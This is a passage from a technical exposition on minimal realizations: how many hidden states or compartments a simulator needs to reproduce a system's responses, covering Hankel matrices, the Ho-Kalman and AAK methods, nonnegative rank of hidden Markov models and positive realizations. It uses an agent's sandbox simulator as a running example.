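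The claim that "the rest need not be simulated" holds only under two conditions. The first is that the world starts at rest. De Schutter points out that an input–output description does not show what happens otherwise. If a pendulum that the agent can't touch is already swinging in front of the sensor, its motion appears in every reading, so the simulator has to include it. The same is true if random disturbances keep the pendulum moving.

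The second condition is that only the agent's experience matters. In another of Kalman's examples, the reduction keeps one variable out of four. The input drives one of the three removed variables, which grows like e^(2t) but doesn't affect any output. A minimal sandbox for that system would give the agent exactly the right readings while omitting a quantity that the agent's own actions make grow without bound. If that quantity is the pressure in a boiler, the operator needs it in the simulation even though the agent doesn't.

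### When the response breaks off

We can record only finitely many values of a system's response, so the *partial realization problem* is to find the smallest linear model that matches the first N. Tether (1970), in *Construction of Minimal Linear State-Variable Models from Finite Input-Output Data*, observed that such a model agrees with the real system for the first N time steps under every sequence of inputs. If a test ends after N steps, this model is therefore enough for the sandbox, even if the real system would have behaved differently later.

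For the two-mode world the answer changes as the readings come in:

| Readings so far | Smallest model | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 number | 1 |
| 2, 1.4 | 1 number | 0 |
| 2, 1.4, 1.06 | 2 numbers | 1 |
| 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854 | 2 numbers | 0 |

After two readings, the only one-number model that fits has the response 2 × 0.7^(k−1). It predicts 0.98 for the third reading, but the actual reading is 1.06. After three readings, a two-number model can still fit any fourth value. The fourth reading determines the model, which then predicts all the later readings correctly.

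Tether gave a test for whether the smallest model that fits N readings is unique. The test uses two positive whole numbers r and s that add up to N, and the block of the Hankel matrix with r rows and s columns. If adding a row leaves the block's rank unchanged, and adding a column does too, then the smallest model is unique up to a change of coordinates, and Ho and Kalman's method finds it. Four readings pass with r = s = 2 and two readings pass with r = s = 1, but three readings fail for every split. The model found from two readings is wrong about the third, so passing the test guarantees a unique smallest model of the readings so far, but not that it will predict the next one.

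If no split passes, the known values fill only the upper-left corner of the table. Tether showed how to count the independent rows already visible there and proved that the rest of the table can be filled in without increasing that number. In his worked example, a system with two inputs and two outputs, the first four terms of the response fix the size at five but leave two entries of the continuation free.

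For one input and one output, Gragg and Lindquist's *On the Partial Realization Problem* (1983) gives a simpler rule. The smallest model is unique if and only if N is at least twice its size. Otherwise, the number of free parameters is twice its size, minus N. The paper also shows how to arrange the models so that each one's matrices contain those of the previous one, so a designer doesn't have to start over when new data arrive.

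Their main example is the sequence 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and so on. A model that stores one constant number fits the first three values. The fourth value, 2, doesn't fit, and the minimal size rises from one to three. The next two values, 3 and 4, determine the three-number model. In that model, each value is the sum of the previous one and the one three places back, so it predicts 4 + 2 = 6 next. The actual value is 5, so the minimal size rises to four, where it stays.

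By Gragg and Lindquist's theorem, when the N-th value forces a larger model, the old and new sizes add up to N. A model that has been right for a long time can therefore turn out to be far too small. For example, a button might have no effect for 99 steps and then move the sensor by 1 for a single step. After 99 readings of zero, the smallest model has no state. The hundredth reading raises the size to 100, and an exact simulator needs all 100 numbers because it has to store which of the last 100 steps included a press.

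A finite record thus gives a lower bound on the size of the world and never an upper one. The designer has to get an upper bound from somewhere else, such as knowledge of how the machine works. Given a guarantee that n numbers suffice, 2n readings determine the whole response. (Hidden Markov models raise a similar question, which the combination lock will make concrete.)

### Noisy readings

Suppose the sensor is off by about 0.01, and the first five readings are 2.01, 1.39, 1.07, 0.85 and 0.72. The 3 × 3 Hankel matrix of these values has determinant 0.0085, so its rank is three. Random errors almost never satisfy an exact linear relation, so a matrix of measurements practically always has full rank, however large it is, and the number of independent rows depends only on how much data there is.

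De Schutter describes the remedy that Sun-Yuan Kung proposed in 1978, which uses the matrix's *singular values* instead of its rank. These nonnegative numbers measure how strongly the matrix acts along a set of perpendicular directions, and the number of nonzero ones equals the rank. They are 3.640, 0.139 and 0 for the exact readings, and 3.645, 0.139 and 0.017 for the noisy ones. The analyst finds where the values drop to the noise level, sets those below it to zero, and applies Ho and Kalman's steps to what remains. The third noisy value is of the same order as the sensor error and the second is about eight times the third, so two is a reasonable choice for the rank.

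That choice depends on knowing the noise level. If one mode had reached the sensor a hundred times more weakly, its singular value would have been too small to distinguish from the errors, and Kung's method would have dropped the mode even though it was a real part of the world.

A model of the right size isn't necessarily the right model, either. Fitting a two-number model to the first four noisy readings gives modes that shrink by factors of 0.80 and 0.21, far from the true 0.9 and 0.5. The fit reproduces those four readings perfectly, but twenty steps after a push it predicts a reading of 0.026, while the actual reading is 0.135. Including the fifth reading improves the factors to 0.85 and 0.36. Several pairs of decaying modes look nearly the same over a few steps, so small errors in the readings cause large errors in the estimated modes.

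The sandbox must also reproduce the sensor's noise. The impulse response gives only the average effect of a push, and an agent used to a noisy sensor would notice a perfectly smooth one. The simulator can add noise that is independent from step to step without storing anything, but it needs extra state if the noise is correlated across steps.

### The best model that is too small

A designer who wants a smaller model than the exact one can get it by dropping the smallest singular values of the Hankel matrix. The resulting matrix usually isn't Hankel, because the entries along each antidiagonal are no longer equal. No linear world then has exactly that matrix, and the Ho–Kalman algorithm produces a model that matches it only approximately.

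Vadim Adamjan, Damir Arov and Mark Krein showed in 1971 that one can do better. Their result is about the *Hankel norm* of the model's error. Suppose the agent makes a sequence of pushes whose squares add up to 1, then stops. The Hankel norm is the largest difference, over all such sequences, between the later readings of the world and those of the model, measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences. It equals the largest singular value of the difference between the infinite Hankel matrices of the world and the model.

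The distance between a matrix and any rank-k approximation is at least the matrix's (k+1)-th singular value, by a standard theorem of linear algebra. Adamjan, Arov and Krein proved that an infinite Hankel matrix has a rank-k approximation that achieves this bound and is itself a Hankel matrix. Requiring the approximation to correspond to an actual linear model therefore does not increase the smallest achievable error. *Optimal Spectral-Norm Approximate Minimization of Weighted Finite Automata* (2021) adds that the best approximation is unique.

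*Multiple singular values of Hankel operators* (2014) states the result for compact Hankel operators, which include those of every stable world with finitely many modes, and assumes that the (k+1)-th singular value is strictly smaller than the k-th. The matrix must also be infinite. For finite matrices, *Optimal Rank-1 Hankel Approximation of Matrices* (2020) shows that the best rank-one Hankel matrix reaches the limit only in special cases. The theorem covers only systems with a single input and a single output, so it does not apply to a model of a random sequence with a separate matrix for each symbol. *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (2022) attempts to extend the theory toward such models.

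The proof is constructive, so we can use it to compute the best one-number model of the two-mode world. The infinite Hankel matrix has singular values 5.975 and 0.621. The optimal model therefore has an error of 0.621, and its response is 1.516 × 0.864^(k−1). Keeping only the first singular value and applying Ho and Kalman's steps gives 1.679 × 0.847^(k−1) instead.

| Steps after a push | World | Best one-number model | Singular-value cut |
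|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.516 | 1.679 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.310 | 1.422 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 1.131 | 1.204 |
| 5 | 0.719 | 0.844 | 0.863 |
| 20 | 0.135 | 0.094 | 0.071 |
| Error in the Hankel norm | 0 | 0.621 | 0.974 |

The optimal model is worse than the cut at the first two readings and again for a few steps around the ninth, but it is closer in the long run. The norm measures total error after the pushing stops, so the best model need not be closer at every step. An agent with a precise sensor would recognise either model after one push, because the sensor would read 1.5 or 1.7 instead of 2. An operator worried about detection needs to compare the total error with the sensor's noise.

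### How much data the algorithm needs

Until recently, most guarantees for such methods described their behavior as the amount of data goes to infinity. Oymak and Ozay (2018), in *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory*, gave a guarantee for a finite run. The experimenter applies random pushes, estimates the impulse response by least squares, and passes the estimate to the Ho–Kalman algorithm.

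Sun and Wang (2025), in *Finite Sample Analysis of System Poles for Ho-Kalman Algorithm*, restate and extend the later published form of that guarantee. They assume that the experimenter knows the true size n, the system is controllable and observable, and the noise is Gaussian. If the error in the Hankel matrix is at most half the matrix's smallest nonzero singular value, then with high probability, and up to a change of coordinates, the error in the matrix A falls at least as fast as 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the length of the run.

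The constant in front is roughly proportional to the largest singular value divided by the square of the smallest nonzero one. For the infinite matrix of the two-mode world, this ratio is about 15. If the modes shrank by factors of 0.9 and 0.8 per step instead, it would be about 137, because similar modes are hard to separate.

For the shrinking factors, which engineers call poles, Sun and Wang obtain a much slower rate, T^(−1/(2n)). The rate is slower because the factors are the eigenvalues of A, which can be extremely sensitive to small changes in A. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9) has 0.9 as a double eigenvalue, but changing the zero to 0.0001 moves the eigenvalues to 0.91 and 0.89, a shift 100 times larger than the change. With n modes, an error of size ε in A can become an error of size ε^(1/n) in the eigenvalues. At Sun and Wang's rate, halving the guaranteed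 error takes 16 times as much data for two modes and about a million times as much for ten.

This is a worst case. When the factors are well apart, as 0.9 and 0.5 are, small errors in A cause errors of proportional size in the factors, and the error eventually shrinks at the 1/√T rate again. Sun and Wang simulated a single system with the factors 0.8 and 0.2, using runs of 1,000 to 10,000 steps and four noise levels, and found that the error fell as the runs grew longer. They did not test how the difficulty grows with n.

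They also conclude that, for a fixed number of sensors and inputs, estimating the poles to a given accuracy requires a number of samples that grows faster than any power of n. Their derivation shows only that their own guarantee needs that many samples, so a better method might need fewer. *Identification with Orthogonal Basis Functions* (2025) makes this look unlikely. It derives a lower bound on the data needed to tell two candidate systems apart, and concludes that any algorithm for locating the poles from finite noisy data may be intrinsically ill-conditioned, particularly in high dimensions.

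The trouble arises because the smallest singular value of a stable system with few sensors shrinks rapidly as n grows. This makes the machine's inner workings harder to learn, but it mostly helps a sandbox. By Adamjan, Arov and Krein's theorem, a tiny singular value marks a part of the world that a simulator can drop with very little error. A machine with a thousand modes that all reach the sensor has rank one thousand, but a model with far fewer numbers may approximate it very closely.

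The sandbox also needs only the response, which is easier to learn than the matrices. Oymak and Ozay show that, for a stable system without internal noise, the amount of data needed to approximate the entire infinite response depends mainly on how long the effect of a push lasts, and not on n. They measure this duration by −1/log λ, where λ is the slowest shrinking factor. The duration is about 9.5 steps for λ = 0.9 and about 100 for λ = 0.99.

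All these guarantees assume that the experimenter chooses the pushes at random, regardless of the readings. An agent at work, however, reacts to what it reads. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) covers this case for both stable and unstable systems. It bounds the error in a finite stretch of the response, estimated from a single run in which an unknown controller chooses the inputs. The controller must keep the combined system stable, since the state of an unstable machine could otherwise grow without limit during the recording. The bound also depends on the controller's behaviour, so if two agents act on the same machine for the same length of time, one agent's logs can be much more useful for building the sandbox than the other's.

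## Two observations with a hidden common cause

For a linear sensor, the sign of a weight depends only on the choice of coordinates, so an exact simulator never needs more states than the rank. But a simulator that samples hidden states uses probabilities as weights, and these cannot be negative. This restriction can require an extra state even with only two observations.

Suppose the agent sees one of the letters a, b, c and d, then one of the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4. After the digit, the world starts over with a new pair. Eight of the sixteen pairs have probability 1/8 each, and the others never occur:

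| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The letter and the digit depend on each other, since a 1 can only follow a or b. In a hidden Markov model, this dependence must come from a hidden common cause, a state h between the two observations that makes them independent once its value is fixed. As with the Hankel matrix, the table is therefore a product of two matrices without negative entries, with one column of the first and one row of the second for each value of h. The smallest number of values that h can take is the *nonnegative rank* of the table.

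### One value more than the rank

Rows a and d have the same sum as rows b and c, so row d equals b + c − a. The first three rows are independent, so the rank is three. After the letter d, a signed simulator can therefore combine the predictions for a, b and c with weights −1, 1 and 1. This gives digit 1 probability −1/2 + 1/2 + 0 = 0 and digit 3 probability 0 + 1/2 + 0 = 1/2, both of which match row d.

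A simulator with genuine probabilities needs four values of h. The pairs a1, b3, c2 and d4 all occur. If the same value of h could occur in both a1 and b3, it could follow the letter a and produce the digit 3, so a3 would sometimes appear, but its probability is zero. No other two of the four pairs can share a value either, because sharing would produce c1, a4, b2, b4 or d2, which also have probability zero. The four pairs therefore need four different values, and four are enough because the simulator can store the letter in h.

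Baeckelant, Vandaele and Gillis (2026), in *Computing Lower Bounds on the Nonnegative Rank via Non-Convex Optimization Solvers*, call such a set of entries a *fooling set*. Its size is a lower bound on the nonnegative rank.

The full simulator also needs a state in which it is about to show a letter, so the Hankel matrix of the whole process has rank four, while the number of hidden states is five. The difference is small here, but it grows without limit in other worlds.

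### Fitting a polygon between two others

The extra value has a geometric explanation. After any letter in this world, digits 1 and 4 together have probability 1/2, and so do digits 2 and 3. The probabilities of digits 1 and 2 determine the other two, so we can plot each prediction as a point with those two probabilities as coordinates. The letter a gives the point (1/2, 1/2), b gives (1/2, 0), c gives (0, 1/2) and d gives (0, 0). These are the corners of a square, and any point outside it would make some digit's probability negative.

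Each value of h also has a prediction for the digit, and so a point. After a letter, the simulator picks a value of h at random, so the letter's point must be a weighted average of the points for h. The polygon with those points as corners must therefore contain an inner polygon, spanned by the letters, and stay inside an outer one, where all probabilities are nonnegative. Here both are the same square, and no triangle fits between them. (Three points cannot leave the plane either, because a triangle that contains the square has to lie in the same plane.)

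The picture also shows why no smaller table has this gap. If the rank is two, the predictions lie on a line segment, and two values of h, one for each end, are enough. If the table has only three rows or three columns, three values of h are always enough.

With noise, the world draws the digit uniformly with probability ε, whatever the letter. This shrinks the inner square towards the centre until its side is t = 1 − ε times that of the outer square. A triangle can then have one corner in the middle of the outer square's bottom side and the other two on its left and right sides, level with the top of the inner square. This triangle contains the inner square if t² + 2t ≤ 1, or t ≤ √2 − 1, and no triangle within the outer square can contain a larger inner square. So three values of h are enough only when the noise replaces at least 59% of the digits, although the rank is three at any noise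 level below 100%.

Any noise makes every pair's probability positive, so the fooling-set argument gives no useful bound, even though the world still needs four values. Whether the world needs the fourth value depends on the sizes of the probabilities as well as on which are zero.

When the rank is three, a method that Alok Aggarwal and colleagues published in 1989 finds the polygon with the fewest corners that fits between the inner and outer polygons. It starts at a point on the outer boundary, draws a line that just touches the inner polygon, follows it until it meets the outer boundary again, and repeats this from each new point until it has gone all the way around. A suitable starting point gives the minimum number of corners. *On Restricted Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Chistikov, Kiefer and colleagues, 2016) adapts this method to exact fractions and shows that it runs in polynomial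 time.

In higher dimensions, the best corners may lie outside the space that the predictions span. Suppose the world flips three coins and shows them all to the agent, giving eight possible first observations. It then picks one coin at random and shows it again with its number, giving six possible second observations. The eight predictions are the corners of a cube, and the outer shape is the same cube, so a simulator that stays in this three-dimensional space needs eight memory values. A simulator that chooses the coin early needs only six, because it stores only which coin it will show and how that coin landed. A fooling set of six entries shows that fewer are not enough, even though the rank of the table is only four.

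A designer who first computes the smallest signed model and then looks for nonnegative coordinates within it would therefore stop at eight. In 1971, Azaria Paz asked whether a probabilistic machine that a smaller one can imitate from every starting distribution must also have a smaller imitator of the same rank. A 1974 paper answered yes, but Chistikov and colleagues used the table behind the coin example to show that the answer is no.

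### How hard the minimum is to find

Joel Cohen and Uriel Rothblum observed in 1993 that a computer can, in principle, always determine the nonnegative rank. To test whether k values are enough, the computer treats the entries of the two factors as unknowns that must be nonnegative and whose products must add up to the entries of the table. For the letter-and-digit world and k = 3, this gives 24 unknowns and 16 equations. Alfred Tarski had already found a procedure that decides whether any finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

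The general procedure is extremely slow, and there is probably no fast one. Stephen Vavasis proved in 2009 that even deciding whether the nonnegative rank equals the ordinary rank is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also quickly solve standard problems such as deciding whether a large logical formula can be satisfied. *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (Shitov, 2016) shows that the nonnegative rank problem is complete for the *existential theory of the reals*, the class of problems that amount to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Any such system can be translated efficiently into a question about a nonnegative rank. These problems are at least as hard as those in NP, and they can be solved with polynomial memory, though perhaps not in polynomial time.

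The problem is easier when k is small and fixed. *A Universality Theorem for Nested Polytopes* (2019) reports that Sanjeev Arora and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for every fixed k, and that Ankur Moitra improved the running time to about (nm)^(ck²) for an n × m table, where c is a constant. Moitra's method needs only about k² unknowns, however large the table is. But for a 4 × 4 table and k = 3, the formula gives about 70 billion steps even if c = 1. Baeckelant and colleagues know of no practical implementation.

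Their own programs compute lower bounds instead. One of their test cases is a 5 × 5 table with entries (i − j)². Dividing the entries by 100 gives the probabilities for a world that shows a number i from 1 to 5 and then a number j, with pairs that are far apart being more likely. The rank and the largest fooling set both give a lower bound of three. A stronger bound is the smallest number of rectangular blocks of cells that cover all the positive entries without including a zero, which is four for this table. Each value of h covers one such block, so h needs at least four values.

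The *self-scaled bound* also uses the sizes of the entries. It assigns each cell a score, possibly negative, such that no single value of h can contribute more than 1 to the total. The total is then at most the number of values. The solver found scores that add up to 4.186, so the world needs at least five values, and remembering i achieves this. Baeckelant and colleagues present the first algorithm that computes this bound directly. For the 11 × 11 version, the bound is 6.004, so at least seven values are necessary.

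Cohen and Rothblum also asked whether at least one of the smallest factorizations of a table of fractions always uses only fractions. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Requires Irrationality* (Chistikov, Kiefer and colleagues, 2016) gives a counterexample with six rows and eleven columns. Its nonnegative rank is five, but every factorization of that size contains irrational numbers, and the smallest one using only fractions has size six. The size-five factorization in the paper, for example, contains √2/11.

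The smallest simulator of a world that shows one of eleven symbols and then one of six, with these probabilities, therefore has irrational transition probabilities. A program with fixed memory that gets its randomness from fair coin flips can only produce events with rational probabilities, so it would have to use the larger model or accept a small error.

### Shrinking a whole process

Suppose a designer has a hidden Markov model with n states and wants to know whether an equivalent one with m states exists. The two models must assign the same probability to every string of observations. Paz proved that if they agree on all strings of at most n + m − 1 symbols, they agree on all strings, so the designer needs only finitely many equations.

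To see why, we can list, for each string, the probability that the first model produces it and ends in each hidden state, then append the same list for the second model with minus signs. This gives each string a vector of n + m entries, which sum to zero exactly when the models assign the string the same probability. The vectors of all strings up to a given length span a space. Raising that length by one either adds at least one dimension to the space or leaves it unchanged, and once it stays unchanged it never grows again. The space starts with one dimension and cannot have more than n + m, so it stops growing by length n + m − 1. The vectors of longer strings are then linear combinations of those up to that length, so if the entries of each shorter string's vector sum to zero, the same holds for every longer string.

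For the two-coin machine and m = 1, strings of two symbols are enough to rule out a one-state model, because one with the right probability for one head would give two heads with probability 0.16 instead of 0.125.

In general, the probabilities of the short strings give a finite system of polynomial equations for the unknown m-state model, and Tarski's procedure can decide whether the system has a solution. But the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. Testing whether a ten-state model with two symbols can be reduced to nine states means comparing the probabilities of 262,144 strings of length 18.

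Kiefer and Wachter's *Stability and Complexity of Minimising Probabilistic Automata* (2014) avoids the list of strings for a closely related kind of machine by adding unknowns for a set of vectors that spans the space and for how each symbol turns these vectors into combinations of one another. Zubia and Jansen's *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (2026) adapts the idea to hidden Markov models. In the example with ten and nine states, this replaces the list with 1,083 extra unknowns and 760 equations.

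Kiefer and Wachter study *probabilistic automata*. Each one reads a sequence of inputs, moves between its states at random, and then accepts or rejects with a probability that depends on the last state. It is in effect a transducer with a single yes-or-no observation at the end. Finding the smallest equivalent signed model takes only about n³ arithmetic operations per input symbol, but finding the smallest genuine automaton is NP-hard.

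Their proof again uses the geometry of nested shapes. In their example, the state of a six-state automaton represents one of five points in a square until the automaton accepts. The points are (0, 0), (0, 3/4), (1/4, 1/2), (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 3/4). One input selects a point, and the next selects one of its coordinates, which is the probability that the automaton accepts. The point (1/4, 1/2) lies halfway between its two neighbours in the list, so the automaton can go to each neighbour with probability 1/2 instead. That leaves five states, none of which is a mixture of the others. But the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1/2) contains all five points, so four states are enough. Deleting redundant states one at a time can't produce this smaller automaton, because two of the triangle's corners are not among the original points. Finding the fewest corners becomes NP-hard in a cube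 whose dimension grows with the problem.

*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) still lists as an open problem whether minimising probabilistic automata is also complete for the existential theory of the reals. The letter-and-digit construction settles this question for hidden Markov models. Any table of joint probabilities defines a model that outputs one symbol, then a second whose probabilities depend on the first, and then starts over. The number of states in the smallest equivalent model is exactly one more than the table's nonnegative rank. Minimising hidden Markov models is therefore at least as hard as finding nonnegative ranks, and the system of equations with extra unknowns shows that it is no harder than the existential theory of the reals.

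These are worst cases. *On the Realization of Hidden Markov Models and Tensor Decomposition* (Ohta, 2020) describes a method by Qingqing Huang and colleagues that efficiently finds the smallest model for almost all hidden Markov models, meaning that it works with probability one when the model's parameters are chosen at random. The method arranges the probabilities in a three-dimensional array, by past, present and future symbols, and splits the array into simple pieces, one per state. But Ohta shows that it fails for an important class of models, in which the hidden state determines the observation. For these models, the number of pieces is at most the rank of the Hankel matrix, so counting them does not reveal the extra states that nonnegativity requires. Designed worlds often belong to this class. In the card robot's simulator, for example, the colour pattern determines the colour on show.

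A designer can also fix the number of states and look for the best approximation. Finesso, Grassi and Spreij (2010), in *Two-step Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Algorithm for the Approximate Realization*, approximate the Hankel matrix by a product of nonnegative factors and then compute the transition probabilities from those factors. They reduced a four-state model to two states, and the divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the models' string probabilities was only about 10⁻⁷. The factorization can stop at a suboptimal solution, so they ran it from 30 random starting points.

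Allowing some error does not remove the difficulty in general. *Local Optimality Does Not Compose* (Zhao, 2026) considers a designer who has only a finite list of target probabilities for tests that may begin in several named starting conditions. Deciding whether some automaton with at most K states meets every target exactly is complete for the existential theory of the reals. The decision is still NP-complete when the designer knows that either some such automaton meets every target exactly or each one misses some target by a clear margin.

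Simulators built for separate tests may also be much smaller than one that passes them all. In Zhao's simplest example, some tests show which of two starting conditions the automaton had, and others show whether it has received a particular input. Two states are enough for each group of tests, but an automaton that passes all of them needs four. With k starting conditions and up to L repetitions of the input, these two numbers become k and k(L + 1).

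## Compartments that can only hold nonnegative amounts

The letter-and-digit world needed an extra hidden value because probabilities cannot be negative. Amounts of a substance cannot be negative either, including the amounts of a drug in the blood, liver and muscles as it moves between them. *Minimal Positive Realizations* (Benvenuti and Farina, 2003) lists drug models among the applications, along with electronic filters that store a signal as quantities of charge.

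Suppose an evaluator gives such a world one dose of size 1 and reads a sensor at every later step. A simulator made of compartments has the same form as the models for the linear sensor, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) and y(t) = Cx(t), but no entry of A, B or C may be negative. The entry of A in row i and column j is the amount that one unit in compartment j adds to compartment i at the next step. B describes which compartments a dose enters, and C describes how strongly the sensor responds to each compartment. Engineers call such a model a *positive realization*. In *A Tutorial on the Positive Realization Problem*, Benvenuti and Farina present the *positive realization problem* as deciding whether a given response has a positive realization of finite size, finding the smallest possible size, and describing all the models of that size.

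Benvenuti writes in *Minimal positive realizations* (2022) that knowing the minimum number of compartments would help determine how many organs take part in a tracer experiment in clinical medicine. In a filter, every compartment takes up space and power. An operator who only wants to give an agent the right readings has less use for this number, because the Ho–Kalman simulator is already exact and the agent never sees its negative numbers. Compartments are necessary when the hardware cannot store a negative amount, or when the operator wants to read the simulator's state as amounts of a drug.

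The *order* of a response is the size of its smallest ordinary linear model. If the order is one or two and no reading is negative, that many nonnegative compartments are enough. The simulator that stores each mode of the two-mode sensor separately is already such a model. For orders of three or more, the smallest positive realization can be larger than the order.

### A cone that the dynamics map into itself

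Y. Ohta, H. Maeda and S. Kodama gave the problem a geometric form in 1984. Start from an ordinary model of minimal size n, with a matrix A and vectors b and c whose entries may have either sign. Its states are points in n-dimensional space. A *polyhedral cone* consists of all sums of nonnegative multiples of finitely many vectors, and its edges are the vectors that the others cannot replace. The response has a positive realization exactly when there is a polyhedral cone K with these properties:

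1. K contains b, the state just after a dose.
2. A maps every state in K to a state in K.
3. Every state in K gives nonnegative readings, now and at all later steps.

The first two properties imply that K contains every state the doses can produce. The third implies that every state in K has nonnegative outputs.

To turn K into a simulator, the designer makes one compartment for each edge. By the second property, A maps each edge to a sum of nonnegative multiples of the edges, and these multiples are the flows out of that edge's compartment. The vector b is also such a sum, and its multiples determine how a dose divides among the compartments. Each compartment's sensor weight is the reading that its edge gives. The ordinary model's state is always the sum of the edges, each multiplied by the amount in its compartment, so both models give the same readings.

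For order three, a plane can cut the cone in a polygon. The designer again needs a polygon with few corners between an inner and an outer shape, but now the dynamics must also map the polygon into itself. This can require an extra compartment. Benvenuti describes a response that repeats the readings 10, 8, 6, 8 forever. Its Hankel matrix has nonnegative rank three, so a triangle fits between the two shapes. However, the dynamics rotate the plane by a quarter turn at each step. Rotation preserves area, so any polygon it maps into itself must map exactly onto itself. A quarter turn can do this to a square but not to a triangle, and the smallest model is a ring of four compartments with sensor weights 10, 8, 6 and 8.

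### Which responses have a finite model

Nonnegative readings alone don't guarantee that a suitable cone exists, but in 1996 Brian Anderson, Manfred Deistler, Lorenzo Farina and Luca Benvenuti proved that one exists whenever a single mode outlasts all the others. After a dose, the state then turns towards the direction of that mode. A state in this direction has strictly positive readings, so a small enough cone around it has the third property. The designer adds b to this cone, then repeatedly applies A to all its edges and adds the results. These also turn towards the slowest mode, so after finitely many steps the new vectors fall inside the existing cone.

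The resulting models can be much larger than necessary. In *An efficient algorithm for positive realizations*, Czaja, Jaming and Matolcsi applied the 1996 construction to a response of order four and got 48 compartments. A version of their own method needed seven. Their method skips readings until the slowest mode dominates, builds a small model for the rest of the response, then adds one compartment in front for each skipped reading.

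Several modes may also last equally long, as when a reading oscillates forever. The Perron–Frobenius theorem restricts such modes. If the largest eigenvalues of a nonnegative matrix have size ρ, they are all the solutions of λ^r = ρ^r for one or more whole numbers r, none of which exceeds the number of compartments. For example, the response 1 + cos(2π(k−1)/12) repeats every twelve steps. Its order is three, but a positive realization must include all twelve solutions of λ^12 = 1, so it needs twelve compartments, with the material moving around them in a ring.

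If the oscillation advances by one radian per step instead, the response is 1 + cos(k−1). It is never negative, but it never repeats exactly, and no finite number of compartments can produce it. An ordinary model still needs only three numbers. Farina, also in 1996, found a complete test for whether a finite compartment model exists. The test splits the readings into interleaved subsequences, such as those at odd and even steps, and splits these again where necessary. A finite compartment model exists exactly when this process ends with a single slowest mode in every subsequence.

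Modes that fade faster can also force extra compartments. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is never negative here. A response with mode factors 1, −0.4 and −0.8 therefore needs at least four compartments, because these factors add up to −0.2. F. I. Karpelevich determined in 1951 where individual eigenvalues can lie. With three compartments and a largest eigenvalue of 1, any complex eigenvalue must lie in the triangle whose corners are the three cube roots of 1. The pair ±0.9i lies outside this triangle, so a response with these factors also needs at least four compartments.

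The most obvious cone can have more edges than necessary. For the readings 2 + (−0.4)^(k−1) + (−0.8)^(k−1), Benvenuti and Farina use the cone spanned by the states that follow a dose, which has five edges, but four compartments are enough. Benvenuti gives a matrix with eigenvalues 1, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.8 that describes a ring of four compartments. Each compartment keeps 10% of its contents, passes 70% to one neighbour and passes 20% to the other. If the dose enters a compartment with sensor weight 4, the neighbour that receives 70% of its contents has weight 0, and the other two have weight 2, then the 0.6 mode cancels out of the readings. The first three readings are 4, 0.8 and 2.8, which match the formula.

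### Order three, N compartments

The gap between the order and the number of compartments can grow without limit even when a single mode outlasts the others. Benvenuti and Farina (1999), in *An example of how positivity may force realizations of 'large' dimension*, showed this with a family of responses that has one member for each whole number N from 4 up:

h_k = 1 − 4 × 0.4^(k−N+1) + 3 × 0.2^(k−N+1).

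| N | Readings after one dose | Order | Compartments in the known model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51, 6, 0, 0, 0.48, 0.768, … | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 313.5, 51, 6, 0, 0, 0.48, … | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 1,719.75, 313.5, 51, 6, 0, 0, … | 3 | 6 |

All members have modes with the same three factors, 1, 0.4 and 0.2. Each member's response is the previous member's response with an extra reading at the start.

For N = 4, an ordinary simulator can store the next three readings, (x, y, z), and replace them at each step with (y, z, 0.08x − 0.68y + 1.6z). The successive states after a dose are b = (51, 6, 0), Ab = (6, 0, 0), A²b = (0, 0, 0.48) and A³b = (0, 0.48, 0.768).

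Three compartments cannot reproduce this response. The first three states, b, Ab and A²b, each have two zeros among their future readings. Each state therefore lies where two boundary planes of the set of states with nonnegative outputs meet, so it is an edge of that set. Any cone K that contains these states and stays within the set must also have them as edges, and with three compartments it has no others. But A³b equals 0.08b − 0.68Ab + 1.6A²b, and the negative coefficient puts it outside K, so A doesn't map K into itself.

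Four compartments, P, Q, R and S, are enough. The dose enters P, and the sensor shows 51 times the amount in P plus 6 times the amount in Q. At each step, P empties into Q and Q into R, while R passes about 1.9% of its contents to S, and S passes about half of its contents back to P. The third and fourth readings are zero because the whole dose is in R and S. Some of it then slowly returns to P and Q. None of the dose is lost, and the reading settles at 1.

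The number of compartments grows because their contributions cannot cancel. In the ordinary model, the third reading is zero because the three modes contribute 1, −4 and 3. In a compartment model, each reading is a sum over all routes from the dose to the sensor, and no route can contribute a negative amount, so a zero at step N means that no material arrives by any route at that step. If a compartment on some route keeps part of its contents at each step, material can stay there for any length of time, so the readings remain positive from the first arrival by that route onwards. That first arrival must therefore come after step N, which requires many compartments when N is large.

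Czaja and colleagues show that N compartments are always enough. For N = 5, the dose enters a new compartment with sensor weight 313.5, which then empties into P. Each further member adds another compartment in the same way.

Benvenuti and Farina also give N as the lower bound, but their geometric argument may have a gap for N above 4. A model with more compartments than the order can contain modes that never appear in the response, and its compartments need not match the edges of a cone in the ordinary state space. Benvenuti reports a system with several inputs and outputs for which five compartments are enough, although the only suitable cone has six edges. Whether this can happen with one input and one output is an open question. The number of compartments must still grow with N, because *A lowerbound on the dimension of positive realizations* (Nagy and Matolcsi, 2003) gives a bound that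 applies to every positive realization. If M is the number of compartments, M(M+1)/2 − 1 + M² must be at least N. For N = 1,000, this means at least 26 compartments, even though the order is three.

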